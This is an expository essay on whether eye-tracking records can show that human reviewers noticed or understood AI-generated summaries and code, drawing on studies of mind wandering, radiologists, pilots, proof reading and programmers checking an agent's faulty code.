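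The study had only four participants, and Reichle and colleagues could not tell whether a student's mind had wandered for the whole two minutes or only on and off. They followed a few people for many days because pilot work suggested that people's minds wander less while eye tracking is new to them. A company that tries eye tracking for an afternoon may therefore see its reviewers reading more attentively than they usually would.

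Later work has not confirmed that longer fixations are a dependable sign of mind wandering. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (Mézière, Hautala and colleagues, 2025) pooled 16 datasets and compared 11 measures. Gaze duration, the measure behind the 1980 theory of reading, barely changed when people's minds wandered (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations across eight datasets). The only two reliable differences were that people skipped slightly more words when their minds wandered (a difference of 0.24) and made fewer fixations per word (0.90).

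The evidence for the larger difference is weaker than it looks. It comes from four datasets, and in two of them, both from children, experts identified mindless readings by looking at plots of the eye movements. Those readings would show unusual gaze because the experts selected them for it. Blinking is also a doubtful sign. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, a 2026 review, links mind wandering to more frequent blinks, but the difference was 0.01 across the seven datasets that Mézière and colleagues pooled.

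A more specific sign of mind wandering appeared in recordings of 56 Finnish adults reading passages from a novel. Readers' eyes sometimes overshoot and skip a long word by accident. Attentive readers often go back to it, but those whose minds were wandering were less likely to.

### What a warning from a detector would mean

Machine-learning programs can combine dozens of weak signs that a reader's mind is wandering. Mézière and colleagues cite detectors from 2014 to 2016 that distinguished mind wandering from attentive reading with 59 to 74 per cent accuracy. The developers tested them on readers whose data had not been used in training, and a company would have to use a detector on a new employee in the same way.

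Suppose a detector correctly classifies 72 per cent of the passages during which a reader's mind wandered and 72 per cent of those read attentively. Research suggests that people's minds wander for 20 to 40 per cent of their reading time. If a reader's mind wanders during 30 of 100 passages, the detector flags about 22 of them, but it also flags about 20 of the 70 attentive ones, so just over half of its warnings are right. If people's minds wandered only 9.3 per cent of the time, about one warning in five would be right. Such a detector may be good enough for reminding someone to reread a paragraph, but not for telling an employee that they weren't paying attention.

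These accuracy figures also depend on people's own reports of whether their minds were wandering. *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* (2026), a review and benchmark of such detectors, describes an experiment that could check the detectors more independently. Participants watched three videos, pressed the space bar whenever they noticed their minds wandering, and took a memory test a week later. If a detector finds real lapses, people should remember less of what they saw during the periods it flags.

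### Radiologists who look at a nodule and miss it

People can also miss something while concentrating on finding it. Radiologists search lung images for nodules, small growths that may be cancer, and often miss nodules they have looked at.

In 1978 Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays, and sorted the missed nodules by how long the radiologists had looked at them. The radiologists had never fixated about 30 per cent of the missed nodules and had looked only briefly at another 25 per cent. They had looked at the remaining 45 per cent for so long that the researchers thought the radiologists had seen something and wrongly dismissed it. In later work on chest X-rays, dwell times on missed lesions averaged more than three times the minimum that researchers associated with detection.

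The eye tracker showed that the radiologists had looked at about 70 per cent of the nodules they missed, but not at the other 30 per cent. Dividing the 70 per cent into 25 and 45 is partly a matter of interpretation. It assumes that a short look means the radiologist failed to recognise the nodule, and that a long look means they recognised a possible nodule and judged it wrongly. But a radiologist could also look for a long time at a patch of lung because a rib made it hard to see, without ever noticing the nodule.

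CT scans are harder to search, because each one is a stack of images that the radiologist scrolls through. In a study reported by Diagnostic Imaging and Health Imaging, Geoffrey Rubin and colleagues tracked radiologists' gaze as they searched for 157 nodules in such scans. The radiologists searched an average of only 26.7 per cent of the lung tissue, and each one's gaze came near between 86 and 143 of the nodules. One radiologist missed 53 of the 100 nodules that came within their gaze, and another missed 21 of 124, or 17 per cent.

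The same recordings strongly support the inference that a radiologist who never looked near a nodule did not notice it. In 990 of 992 correct detections, the radiologist's gaze had come within 50 pixels of the nodule.

### Unexpected things in plain view

People focused on a task, such as looking for a particular thing, may fail to notice something unexpected. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, found five papers that specifically tested for it in radiology.

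In the best known of these studies, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules. They had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it, and 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

The experiment shows that people searching for one kind of thing can fail to notice another kind in the same place. It doesn't show how often radiologists miss things that matter to patients, because the object they missed was a gorilla and not a sign of disease. An AI system may make errors that nobody has thought to look for. For example, a purchasing employee checking the figures in a summary could look straight at the wrong supplier's name and not notice the mistake.

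Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, applied the idea to written text. They asked physicians to interpret four radiology reports, one of which contained either an examination finding in the wrong place or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*, and compared how often physicians detected each insertion. The study did not record gaze, so it cannot show whether a physician who missed the quotation skipped the line or read it without noticing anything odd.

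### Pilots who looked at the wrong mode

Supervising an autopilot is more like reviewing AI output, because the machine does the work and a person checks it. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, discusses a 2007 experiment that Mumaw helped to run. Twenty experienced airline pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. At one point the researchers arranged for the autopilot to be in a mode that would keep the aircraft at its cruising altitude when it was time to descend. A label on the display named the mode.

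Four pilots made sure the autopilot was in the right mode before the descent. Nine of the other 16 fixated the label but did not act on it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

Mumaw and Billman point out that these nine pilots may not have registered which mode the label named, or may have registered it without knowing what that mode would do. The researchers also tested the pilots' knowledge of the autopilot and found gaps. Some of the nine probably noticed the label but misunderstood it, so nine is an upper limit on the number who looked at the label without noticing it.

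Pilots can also fixate a display while listening to a radio message or thinking about a holiday. Conversely, they can notice movement at the edge of their vision, such as a fast change in the airspeed reading, before looking at it.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed similar findings in 2010 and described some of them as looking but not seeing. In some experiments, people accepted an automated system's wrong diagnosis of a fault after calling up the readings that contradicted it. In others, people missed failures of the automation even when researchers put the automated task in the centre of their view. Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation was that people who trust a machine give less attention to what it is doing, even when the information is in front of them.

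Fixating without noticing is a particular problem for gaze records of AI review. When reviewers trust the AI system most, their looks at the source may be the weakest evidence that they noticed what it says. A coverage rule would make these reviewers look more often without reducing their trust. The experiments on diagnosis recorded what people opened, not where they looked, so they don't show how often people fixate on something without noticing it.

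### Words that readers never fixate

A reader can also take in a word without fixating on it. Whether this undermines a gaze record depends on the length of the text the analyst asks about.

An analyst can't conclude that a reader missed a single word or short phrase just because the record has no fixation on it. In the Finnish recordings, people skipped words of fewer than five letters more than 75 per cent of the time, whether or not their minds were wandering. *EMTeC*, a collection of eye movements on machine-generated texts, puts the average saccade in reading at seven to nine letter spaces. The phrase "30 days" takes up seven, so a reader's eyes could easily land before it and then after it. The word "not" takes up three and can reverse the meaning of a clause.

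According to *A Comparison of Eye Movement Measures across Reading Efficiency Quartile Groups*, more experienced readers generally make fewer fixations per word and take in more text with each one. A rule that rewarded reviewers for fixating a large share of the words would therefore favour weaker readers.

Counting the words a reviewer fixated would also favour proofreading over reading for meaning. In *One page of text*, Strukelj and Niehorster (2018) had people read single pages normally, read them thoroughly, skim them or check their spelling. People who checked the spelling skipped fewer words and spent longer on the page than normal readers, but scored lower on comprehension. Someone who proofreads an AI summary could therefore fixate nearly every word and be less likely than a normal reader to notice that it makes no sense.

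Skipping matters much less for a whole line. A line of 12 words has about 70 characters, so a person reading normally would fixate on it eight to ten times. A reader may skip half the words but will hardly ever skip the whole line and still know its content. The main exception is a very short line, such as the last two words of a paragraph. The two-line blocks in the coverage rule would receive 16 to 20 fixations each, and a paragraph would receive dozens.

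Skilled readers skip some words, but the smallest region that an ordinary tracker can reliably measure in closely spaced text is large enough that these skips make little difference. If the tracker records no fixations on a whole paragraph, skilled reading is not a plausible explanation.

### How often a look fails, and how to measure it for AI text

Most of the well-known figures give the share of misses in which the person had looked at what they missed. A company whose records show that a reviewer looked at something needs the reverse, the share of looks that end in a miss. The table gives both where the published numbers allow. For the gorilla and autopilot studies, the last column assumes that everyone who noticed the problem had looked at it.

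| What people looked at | Misses in which the person had looked | Looks that ended in a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules on chest X-rays | about 70% | unknown |
| Nodules in CT scans, radiologist with the lowest recognition rate | 53 of 110 (48%) | 53 of 100 (53%) |
| Nodules in CT scans, radiologist with the highest recognition rate | 21 of 54 (39%) | 21 of 124 (17%) |
| Gorilla in a CT scan | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
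| Wrong autopilot mode | 9 of 16 (56%) | 9 of 13 (69%) |

The figures in the last column range from 17 to 75 per cent, and none of them should be used as an estimate for AI text. The rate may be lower for contracts, because "30 days" is easy to read, whereas a nodule is faint and can look like a blood vessel. Two other differences could make it higher. A reviewer has to compare two documents, while a radiologist can see a nodule in one place. The radiologists in these experiments also knew that there were nodules to find, whereas people who review a good AI system may have stopped expecting errors.

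The table leaves out the study of novel readers because it counted moments of reading, not missed items. Its figure of 9.3 per cent also doesn't apply directly to reviewers of AI outputs. A one-page summary leaves less time for the mind to wander than an hour of Jane Austen, but a supply contract is probably less interesting to read.

One dataset in the meta-analysis is closer to reviewing. Thirty people, aged 17 to 20, read 50 German stories in which researchers had planted errors, ranging from wrong words to complete gibberish. The researchers treated an overlooked error as a sign of a lapse of attention, so they did not have to rely on readers' own reports, and examined eye movements on the words leading up to it. Gaze durations before overlooked errors did not reliably differ from those before noticed errors, but they were less closely tied to word length and frequency. However, readers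 could find the errors from the story alone, without checking a second document.

An experiment on AI text would need both the source and the output, such as a contract and an AI-written summary. Researchers could give these to 400 reviewers, with the wrong notice period in half of the summaries. They would space the lines widely, as Mézière and colleagues did, so that the tracker could distinguish them. They would also use a notice period that reviewers would be unlikely to guess, such as 47 days. Once a reviewer had fixated the figure in both documents, the screen would go blank. Mumaw and Billman describe a similar technique for pilots, in which an evaluator briefly hides the display and asks for the current value of a flight parameter.

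The reviewer would then say whether the documents disagreed anywhere, and only afterwards what notice period each one gave, because asking for the figures first would give the answer away. Someone who can't give the contract's figure seconds after fixating it has probably looked without noticing. Someone who gives both figures correctly but saw no disagreement noticed each number and failed to compare them. Beth would remember the 90 days but not the 30, so her failure would be one of memory.

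Each reviewer could take part only once, since anyone who has seen the blank screen will start memorising numbers. If all 200 reviewers with a wrong summary fixated both figures and 30 per cent of them missed the disagreement, the margin of error, by the formula for seeded errors, would be about 6 percentage points either way. The researchers should also have another group review the same summaries without an eye tracker and compare how many wrong ones each group approves, in case people read more attentively when they know a tracker is recording their eyes.

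## Whether gaze can tell understanding from its absence

The reviewer who mistook the payment period in clause 9 for the notice period noticed the figure but misunderstood it. If misunderstanding shows in eye movements, a company could use gaze records to find such reviewers before they approve anything.

Much of the evidence comes from proof validation, reading a purported mathematical proof to decide whether it is correct. Of the tasks that mathematics educators study, this is the closest to approving an AI system's work. Someone else has written the text, and it can look convincing and still be wrong. The author usually leaves out some of the reasons why one line follows from another, so the reader has to supply them and check them.

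### Mathematicians and students judging the same proofs

Inglis and Alcock showed six short purported proofs to 18 first-year mathematics undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians, all from Loughborough University in England. Participants read each proof for as long as they liked, then said whether it was valid and how certain they were. The groups' total reading times did not differ significantly, so timestamps would have been little help in telling the groups apart.

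Three of the proofs contain clear mistakes, while the validity of the other three is open to argument.

| Proof | Mathematicians who rejected it (of 12) | Undergraduates who rejected it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (clear mistake) | 12 | 9 |
| 4 (clear mistake) | 12 | 7 |
| 6 (clear mistake) | 12 | 10 |
| 2 (open to argument) | 5 | 7 |
| 3 (open to argument) | 7 | 14 |
| 5 (open to argument) | 6 | 7 |

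The mathematicians rejected the flawed proofs every time. The undergraduates rejected them in 26 of 54 cases, about the rate expected by chance.

The mathematicians disagreed over the other proofs partly because their standards differed. One thought Proof 5 was probably valid but left too many assumptions unstated. Two people can understand a proof equally well and still reach opposite verdicts, so the clearly flawed proofs test understanding better.

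The two groups also looked at the proofs differently. The undergraduates spent 55 per cent of their dwell time on formulae, compared with 45 per cent for the mathematicians. Both groups looked at the formulae for roughly the same total time (370 and 349 seconds), but the mathematicians spent longer on the words in between, where the logic of a proof usually appears. The mathematicians also moved between lines more often, averaging 78.8 saccades between lines per proof, compared with 53.3 for the undergraduates. Most of the extra saccades were between neighbouring lines.

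The recordings also contradicted what several mathematicians had said in earlier research, that they skim a proof for its overall structure before reading the details. In this experiment, mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time, on average, which is much too late for a quick skim. One participant said afterwards that she normally skims first, but her eye movements showed that she had not. Self-reports were also inaccurate in *How Do We Read Formal Claims?*, an eye-tracking study of 34 students reading proofs about algorithms, and the students' prior preparation did not predict their results well either. A company would therefore gain little by replacing gaze records with a question such as "Did you understand this?"

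### A true theorem with a false step

Proof 6 is supposed to show that infinitely many prime numbers leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. The theorem is true, so nobody can reject the proof by showing that its conclusion is wrong. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, and list them all.
2. Multiply them together, add 4 and call the result *a*. Dividing *a* by 4 leaves a remainder of 1.
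3. If a number leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4, so does at least one of the primes that divide it.
4. None of the listed primes divides *a*, because each of them divides the product but not the 4.
5. So no prime of the right kind divides *a*, which contradicts step 3.

Step 3 is false. When divided by 4, 9 leaves a remainder of 1, but its only prime factor, 3, leaves a remainder of 3. The smallest possible list shows why the proof fails. If 5 were the only prime of the right kind, *a* would be 5 + 4 = 9. As step 4 says, 5 doesn't divide 9, but there is no contradiction, because 9 is 3 × 3.

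All 12 mathematicians rejected this proof, and so did 10 of the 18 undergraduates. Inglis and Alcock counted the times a person's gaze went from one line to the line before and back. They interpreted this sequence as a search for the unstated reason that connects the two lines, which researchers call a warrant. The proof has nine lines and therefore eight transitions between consecutive lines. The researchers classified six of these as needing a warrant and two as not needing one, for example because the next line only defines *a*. The mathematicians made 14.9 more of these sequences at transitions that needed a warrant than at those that didn't, while the undergraduates made only 5.0 more.

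That fits the idea that the mathematicians were looking for reasons, but it could also simply reflect the number of transitions of each kind. If the counts are totals, as the description suggests, they cover six transitions that need a warrant and only two that don't. Someone who looks back *r* times at every transition would then make 6*r* − 2*r* = 4*r* more sequences at those that need one. Looking back about 3.7 times per transition would produce the mathematicians' figure, and 1.25 times would produce the undergraduates', even if neither group could tell which transitions needed a warrant. Inglis and Alcock acknowledge that people may make the same eye movements when searching the text more generally.

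An eye tracker may also fail to detect the check that exposes the false step. To refute step 3, a reader has to think of 9, which doesn't appear in the proof. A reader who looks at the line while trying out 5, 9 and 13 could have much the same gaze record as one who looks at it and believes it. A check of the wrong notice period is easier to detect, because the figure that contradicts it is in clause 14. But an AI system can also make a false general claim that reviewers can refute only from their own knowledge, and then there may be no second place for them to look.

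### From group averages to one reader

All these differences are between group averages, and individual readers overlap a great deal. Mathematicians and undergraduates differed by 0.8 standard deviations in saccades between lines. If the two groups were equally large and followed normal curves with the same spread, the best cut-off would classify about 66 per cent of people correctly, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

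Even a perfect classifier of this kind would only identify who is a mathematician, not who understood the proof. More than half of the undergraduates rejected Proof 6. Comparing their gaze with that of the eight who accepted it would be more useful, but Inglis and Alcock compared only undergraduates with mathematicians. As they warn, a fixation doesn't show whether the reader succeeded in processing the text.

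Lopez (2025), in *Challenging the Eye-Mind Link Hypothesis*, compared students who succeeded at finding errors in short Java programs with those who failed. The participants were 31 programming students at a university in Metro Manila, one of whom was excluded from the analysis because the tracker had recorded no fixations. For three of the exercises, Lopez divided the screen into 400 squares and mapped separately where the successful and unsuccessful students had looked. The maps looked almost the same. Some students apparently looked near the faulty line and then named a different line as the error.

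A statistical test nevertheless found significant differences for two of the three exercises, but I don't put much weight on those results. The test compares each member of one group with each member of the other and counts how often the first scores higher. In the first exercise, 18 students succeeded and 12 failed, so the count can be at most 18 × 12 = 216, but the reported value is 80,468. That value fits a comparison between the 400 squares on one map and the 400 on the other. If so, the results describe differences between parts of the screen and don't show that other students would differ in the same way. The study is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

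### Reading to understand and reading to check

Gaze may not even show whether a person is trying to check a text or only trying to follow it. In a later experiment on proofs, experts and novices each read two proofs, with instructions to understand one and to judge whether the other was valid. The researchers compared where people looked, how much effort they seemed to be making and how they moved through the text, and found negligible differences between the two kinds of reading.

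This may be because following a proof properly involves checking it. A reader who wants to know why line 8 follows from line 7 has to look for a reason, and will notice if there isn't one. The two kinds of reading may also differ in ways that eye movements don't reflect. Either way, an analyst could not have told from the recordings which instruction a person had received.

A reader's purpose sometimes changes gaze a good deal, as when people check spelling, but they can do that without following the argument. An employee reading the AI summary to learn what the contract says and one reading it to find mistakes may look at it in much the same way. The useful difference would be that the second employee also opens the contract.

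### Training that changed both gaze and understanding

Experiments that change how people read are better evidence than comparisons between experts and beginners, who differ in many other ways. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis tested a self-explanation course that students studied alone in 15 to 20 minutes. It taught them to identify the main idea in each line of a proof and explain the line to themselves, using earlier lines or what they already knew.

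In the first of three experiments, 76 undergraduates studied either this course or a text on the history of right-angled triangles, and then read a proof. Those who took the course scored 18.2 out of 28 on a test of how well they understood the proof, and the others scored 14.2. The course group also gave about twice as many real explanations (11.5 compared with 5.8), such as a definition that justified a step, when commenting aloud on each line.

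In the second experiment, students read silently while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Each student read one proof, then was given either the training or the history text, and then read another proof. Among the 28 students with usable recordings, the trained students scored 7.56 out of 10 on the second proof and the others scored 5.56. The trained students also had longer fixations (301 milliseconds compared with 276) and moved between lines more often. Reading time did not differ significantly between the groups.

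Students randomly assigned to the training looked back at earlier lines more and understood more, on average, than those who weren't. This is probably the best evidence that gaze while reading a proof is related to understanding. But the training could have caused both changes separately. Trained students had been told to relate each line to earlier ones, so they had a reason to look back whether or not they understood what they found. The experiment also doesn't show that the students who looked back most understood best.

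The training also worked outside the laboratory. In the third experiment, 107 students took part during ordinary calculus lectures, and those who had received the training still did somewhat better on a new proof 20 days later. A company could try something similar with its reviewers without an eye tracker, for example by asking them to explain to themselves which clause supports each sentence of a summary.

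Researchers added recorded explanations and animations to written proofs to make them easier to follow, and students liked the additions. In a test straight after reading, 21 students who used the enhanced version of a proof did about as well as 28 who read the plain text. Two weeks later, the enhanced group's scores had fallen by 2.8 points out of 18, compared with 1.3 for the plain-text group.

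The researchers then recorded the gaze of 34 other students as they read both kinds of proof. Fixations averaged 301 milliseconds on the plain text. On the enhanced version, they averaged 300 while the explanation was playing and 287 when it wasn't. The researchers suggested that students made less effort on their own when help was available, and so remembered less. That is plausible, but the tracker recorded a different group of students from those who forgot more. The tracked students also understood both versions about equally well when tested straight away, despite the difference in their fixations.

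These experiments give no consistent rule for interpreting fixation length. Students who had learned to explain proofs to themselves made longer fixations and understood more. In Inglis and Alcock's experiment, however, undergraduates made longer fixations on formulae than mathematicians did (433 milliseconds compared with 343) and were much worse at spotting flawed proofs. Long fixations are probably a sign of effort in both cases, and people make an effort both when they are thinking carefully and when they are struggling. Hodds and colleagues warn against giving a particular meaning to any single fixation, and the same caution seems right for a reader's average fixation length when the analyst knows nothing else about that reader.

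### Why time limits change gaze and comprehension together

Movements back to earlier text are also hard to interpret. In *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 39 people read English texts with a time limit of 30, 60 or 90 seconds. The table gives the averages for the shortest and longest limits.

| Measure | 30 seconds | 90 seconds |
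|---|---|---|
| Reading speed (words a minute) | 192 | 166 |
| Share of words skipped | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Regression rate | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Share of questions answered correctly | 0.59 | 0.83 |

When people had more time, they looked back at earlier text more often and understood more. Because the time limit affected both, these averages don't show that such regressions are a sign of understanding. Time alone would have been enough to predict which readers would do better. In the PISA word problems, regressions were a sign of difficulty.

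Bai and colleagues built a computer simulation that explains how regressions can accompany both good and poor comprehension. The simulated reader chooses which letters to look at within a word, which word to look at next and which sentence to read or reread. At each level, it weighs how much a look is likely to improve its comprehension against the time and effort required. It can't directly measure how well it has understood the text, so it relies on an estimate. When the estimate is low and there is time to spare, it goes back. A regression is therefore a response to a problem that the reader has detected, and it often solves the problem.

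The simulation reproduced the main effects of the time limits. Bai and colleagues also tried a version with unlimited memory, which answered more questions correctly than people did and went back less often. By this account, a reader who rarely goes back may have an excellent memory.

Such a reader may also be wrong without knowing it. The simulated reader goes back when it believes it has not understood, but someone who confidently misunderstands has no such belief. The employee who mistakes the payment period for the notice period would have no reason to reread. If people work in roughly this way, confident misunderstandings, which matter most in a review, are the least likely to affect a person's eye movements. This is a prediction that still needs testing, because the simulation only matches averages. Researchers could compare the eye movements of people who give a wrong answer confidently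 with those of people who give it hesitantly.

### Predicting comprehension with machine learning

No single measure separates readers who understood from those who didn't, so researchers have tried using machine learning to combine many measures, as they did for mind wandering. The largest test so far uses OneStop, a set of recordings of 360 adults reading *Guardian* articles. After each paragraph, which averaged 109 words, the text disappeared and the reader answered one multiple-choice question about it. Shubi, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements*, tried to predict from a reader's gaze on the paragraph whether that reader would answer correctly.

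That is close to what a company would want to know about one reviewer and one clause. Earlier researchers had mostly predicted a person's total score over many questions. This is easier, but a total score can't show which passage the person misunderstood.

Shubi and colleagues tested three new models, several older ones, and one given only the text, with no gaze data. A text-only model can do better than guessing because some questions are harder than others, so comparing the other models with it shows how much of their success comes from gaze. Adding gaze improved the predictions only in some cases, and usually by little. Shubi and colleagues suggest that the models may be too weak, that the data may be too limited, or that eye movements may not reflect comprehension in this much detail.

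Reading time is another simple baseline. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) used it when testing whether programs could tell ordinary reading from a search for particular information, because measuring it doesn't require an eye tracker. Reading time can be hard to outperform. In the first self-explanation experiment, the time students spent studying the proof correlated with their comprehension scores at 0.44.

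Some earlier successes had a more basic flaw. *A Discriminative Model for Identifying Readers and Assessing Text Comprehension* (Makowski, Jäger and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that one group's programs had used eye movements between the question and the text. Readers could see both, so the programs learned from people looking for the answer. Someone who goes straight to the right sentence after seeing the question will probably answer correctly, but that is weak evidence that they understood the text when they first read it.

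Makowski and colleagues also criticised a 1990 study that had tested its predictions on the same data it had used to make them. They avoided both problems in their own experiment, in which 62 students read 12 short German texts on biology and physics and answered three questions on each. The programs predicted whether a student would get at least two answers right, for students and texts that were not in the training data. None of the programs did better than always predicting the more common outcome, which was correct 70.1 per cent of the time.

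From the same recordings, the best program could identify which of the 62 students was reading a new text, with up to 91.5 per cent accuracy. The comparison is a little unfair, because the program had been trained on recordings of each student reading 11 other texts. Even so, it helps to explain the failure with comprehension. People's habits of eye movement differ greatly, and the effects of understanding are much smaller, so a program can easily misclassify a new reader's personal habit as a sign of confusion.

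### Results on new readers and new texts

Newer programs have improved only slightly on this. In *LEXIC*, Lee, Go and colleagues (2026) used the half of OneStop in which people read without seeing the question first. Their program receives the position and duration of each fixation, the pupil size, and the length and rarity of the word. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen reading that led to a correct answer above one that led to a wrong answer. On this measure, guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program would score 1.

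| What was new to the program | Score |
|---|---|
| The text | 0.529 |
| The reader | 0.554 |
| Both | 0.520 |

The bottom row matters most to a company when a new hire reviews new contracts. It's also the least certain, because the test sets were small and the scores varied widely. Two older programs that Lee and colleagues retrained did no better than guessing on new texts or new readers. With all three kinds of test pooled, LEXIC scored 0.542. The best published programs in EyeBench, a shared set of tests for this kind of prediction, scored between 0.56 and 0.63. Those programs also use large language models to process the text, so some of their advantage may come from recognising difficult passages or questions.

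Part of the problem is that no program could predict the answers perfectly. A reader who understood nothing still has a one-in-four chance of choosing the right option, and one who understood nearly everything may be asked about the one point they missed. On the other hand, the recordings were made with research-grade trackers and well-spaced text, which an office would not provide.

### The accuracy needed to judge one reviewer

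Readers in this part of OneStop answered 81.2 per cent of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted a correct answer would be right 81.2 per cent of the time but would never find anyone who had misunderstood. Balanced accuracy, a fairer measure, averages the share of correct answers that a program identifies and the share of wrong answers it identifies. On new readers, LEXIC's balanced accuracy was 53.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

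Suppose, for simplicity, that the program correctly identifies 53.5 per cent of the readings that end in a wrong answer and 53.5 per cent of those that end in a correct one. Out of 1,000 readings, 188 end in a wrong answer, and the program warns about 101 of them. It also warns about 378 of the 812 that end in a correct answer. Only 21 per cent of its warnings are therefore right, hardly better than the 19 per cent a company would get by picking readings at random. If the program's ratings followed normal curves, a score of 0.63, the best in EyeBench, would correspond to a balanced accuracy of roughly 59 per cent, and about one warning in four would be right.

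The same arithmetic shows how accurate a program would have to be. If a share *q* of readers have misunderstood, and the program correctly classifies a share *s* of both kinds of reader, then the share of its warnings that are right is

*qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*))

The table gives the accuracy needed to meet each of three possible requirements. The left-hand column of figures applies if readers misunderstand as often as participants in OneStop answered wrongly, and the right-hand column applies if one reader in 20 misunderstands.

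| Requirement | 18.8% misunderstand | 5% misunderstand |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the warnings are right | 81.2% | 95.0% |
| Nine in ten warnings are right | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| 99 in 100 readers without a warning have understood | 95.8% | 83.9% |

As with mind wandering, the program can be less accurate if the company uses it to remind employees rather than to accuse them. For reminders, the company might accept warnings that are right half the time. I think at least nine in ten should be right before it tells an employee that they approved a summary without understanding it. Current programs are far from either standard.

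A program could judge a person's understanding more reliably by combining their gaze data from many documents, much as a longer test with seeded errors gives a more reliable score. But it would then be estimating how well that person usually understands what they read, so it could correctly rate Beth as an excellent reader and still fail to detect that she got this notice period wrong.

The programs are also trained with people's answers to questions as the measure of understanding, so at best they can predict how a person would answer. Makowski and colleagues hoped that such predictions would one day make the questions unnecessary. But asking someone who has reviewed a supply contract what notice period clause 14 gives takes about ten seconds, so there is little need to predict the answer.

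## Whether gaze predicts who catches errors in AI output

Even if gaze reveals little about understanding, a company might want to record it to flag reviews that may be bad. This could work if reviewers who catch errors look at AI output differently from those who miss them. Testing for such a difference requires an experiment that records where people look and whether they find errors known to the researchers. One of the few such experiments is *Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, in which programmers worked with an AI agent that sometimes gave them faulty code.

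### Programming with an agent that makes mistakes

Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks, such as adding up members' charges or merging overlapping class times. The agent wrote its code straight into the file, and participants had to get the code through automatic checks before handing it in. They knew that the checks covered only basic functions. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a fault that made it fail the checks, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed.

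Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. They wore glasses that recorded their gaze, and the researchers also logged their typing, test runs and messages.

In the billing task, the program had to subtract refunds from a member's total and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds as well. If a member paid $40 and got $40 back, the code gave a total of $40 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge, which the code handled correctly, would not necessarily reveal this. To catch the silent defect, the participant had to try a refund or spot the mistake in the code.

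The researchers had usable results for 71 silent-defect tasks and traced how far participants got in each.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects outside this route, which makes 28 of 71, or 39 per cent. The largest drop-off came early, in 23 tasks where participants checked only in a general way, for example by asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five others, they had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not realise what it meant, much as Beth read clause 14 and still approved the summary. The four tasks that ended after participants recognised the defect but before they repaired it would count as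 successes in a contract review, because a reviewer there only has to reject the summary.

Participants who missed defects were usually confident anyway. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 (79 per cent) of the 43 unresolved tasks. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved tasks and 3.49 for unresolved ones. But they gave these ratings afterwards, when anyone who had found a defect knew that their checking had worked.

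### Gaze rates pointed in two directions

Comparing all 28 resolved tasks with all 43 unresolved ones, the researchers found three differences in gaze.

| Measure | Resolved | Unresolved | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations per minute | 146.97 | 167.36 | 0.042 |
| Saccades per minute | 169.04 | 196.66 | 0.034 |
| Average saccade size | 7.14° | 8.42° | 0.009 |

In these figures, participants who caught defects had calmer eye movements, but this pattern did not hold within individuals. Sixteen participants resolved one of their silent defects and missed the other. Their saccade rate and size did not differ reliably between the two tasks. The difference in fixation rate reversed, and they made 7.39 more fixations per minute on the task they resolved (*p* = 0.008).

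Both results can be true if people differ in their usual fixation rates. Suppose an experienced programmer makes 147 fixations a minute when catching a defect and 140 when missing one, while a beginner makes 177 and 170, so each makes seven more when successful. If they each review code with four defects, and the experienced programmer catches three and the beginner one, the average is 154.5 for the caught defects and 162.5 for the missed ones, so catching defects seems to go with fewer fixations.

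Skill mattered in the experiment. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent of the silent defects and the six beginners resolved 17 per cent, though both groups were small. Skill might also explain the reversal, but that is a guess. Whatever the explanation, a company that judged one employee's reviews over time against the overall averages could end up flagging that employee's better reviews.

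The researchers then fitted a model that accounted for task duration, task order and repeated measurements of the same people. The odds ratio for resolving a defect was 1.67 for fixation rate (95 per cent credible interval 0.87 to 3.22) and 5.32 for task duration (2.50 to 11.35). If these ratios are per standard deviation, as is common, increasing fixation rate by that much would raise the chance of resolving a defect from 39 to about 52 per cent, and increasing task duration by one standard deviation would raise it to about 78 per cent.

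The interval for fixation rate includes 1, which would mean no relationship, but it also includes a tripling of the odds, so the experiment did not show that fixation rate is useless. Such intervals narrow roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so halving this one on the logarithmic scale would take about four times as many tasks, or 284. If the estimate stayed at 1.67, the interval would then run from about 1.2 to 2.3.

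A more important limitation is that these measures are rates over a whole task, so they don't show how long anyone looked at the faulty line. A participant could make 150 fixations a minute without ever looking at the code that handles refunds. The results are evidence against using overall gaze rates as a sign of a good review, but they don't show whether gaze on the defect itself would be a better sign.

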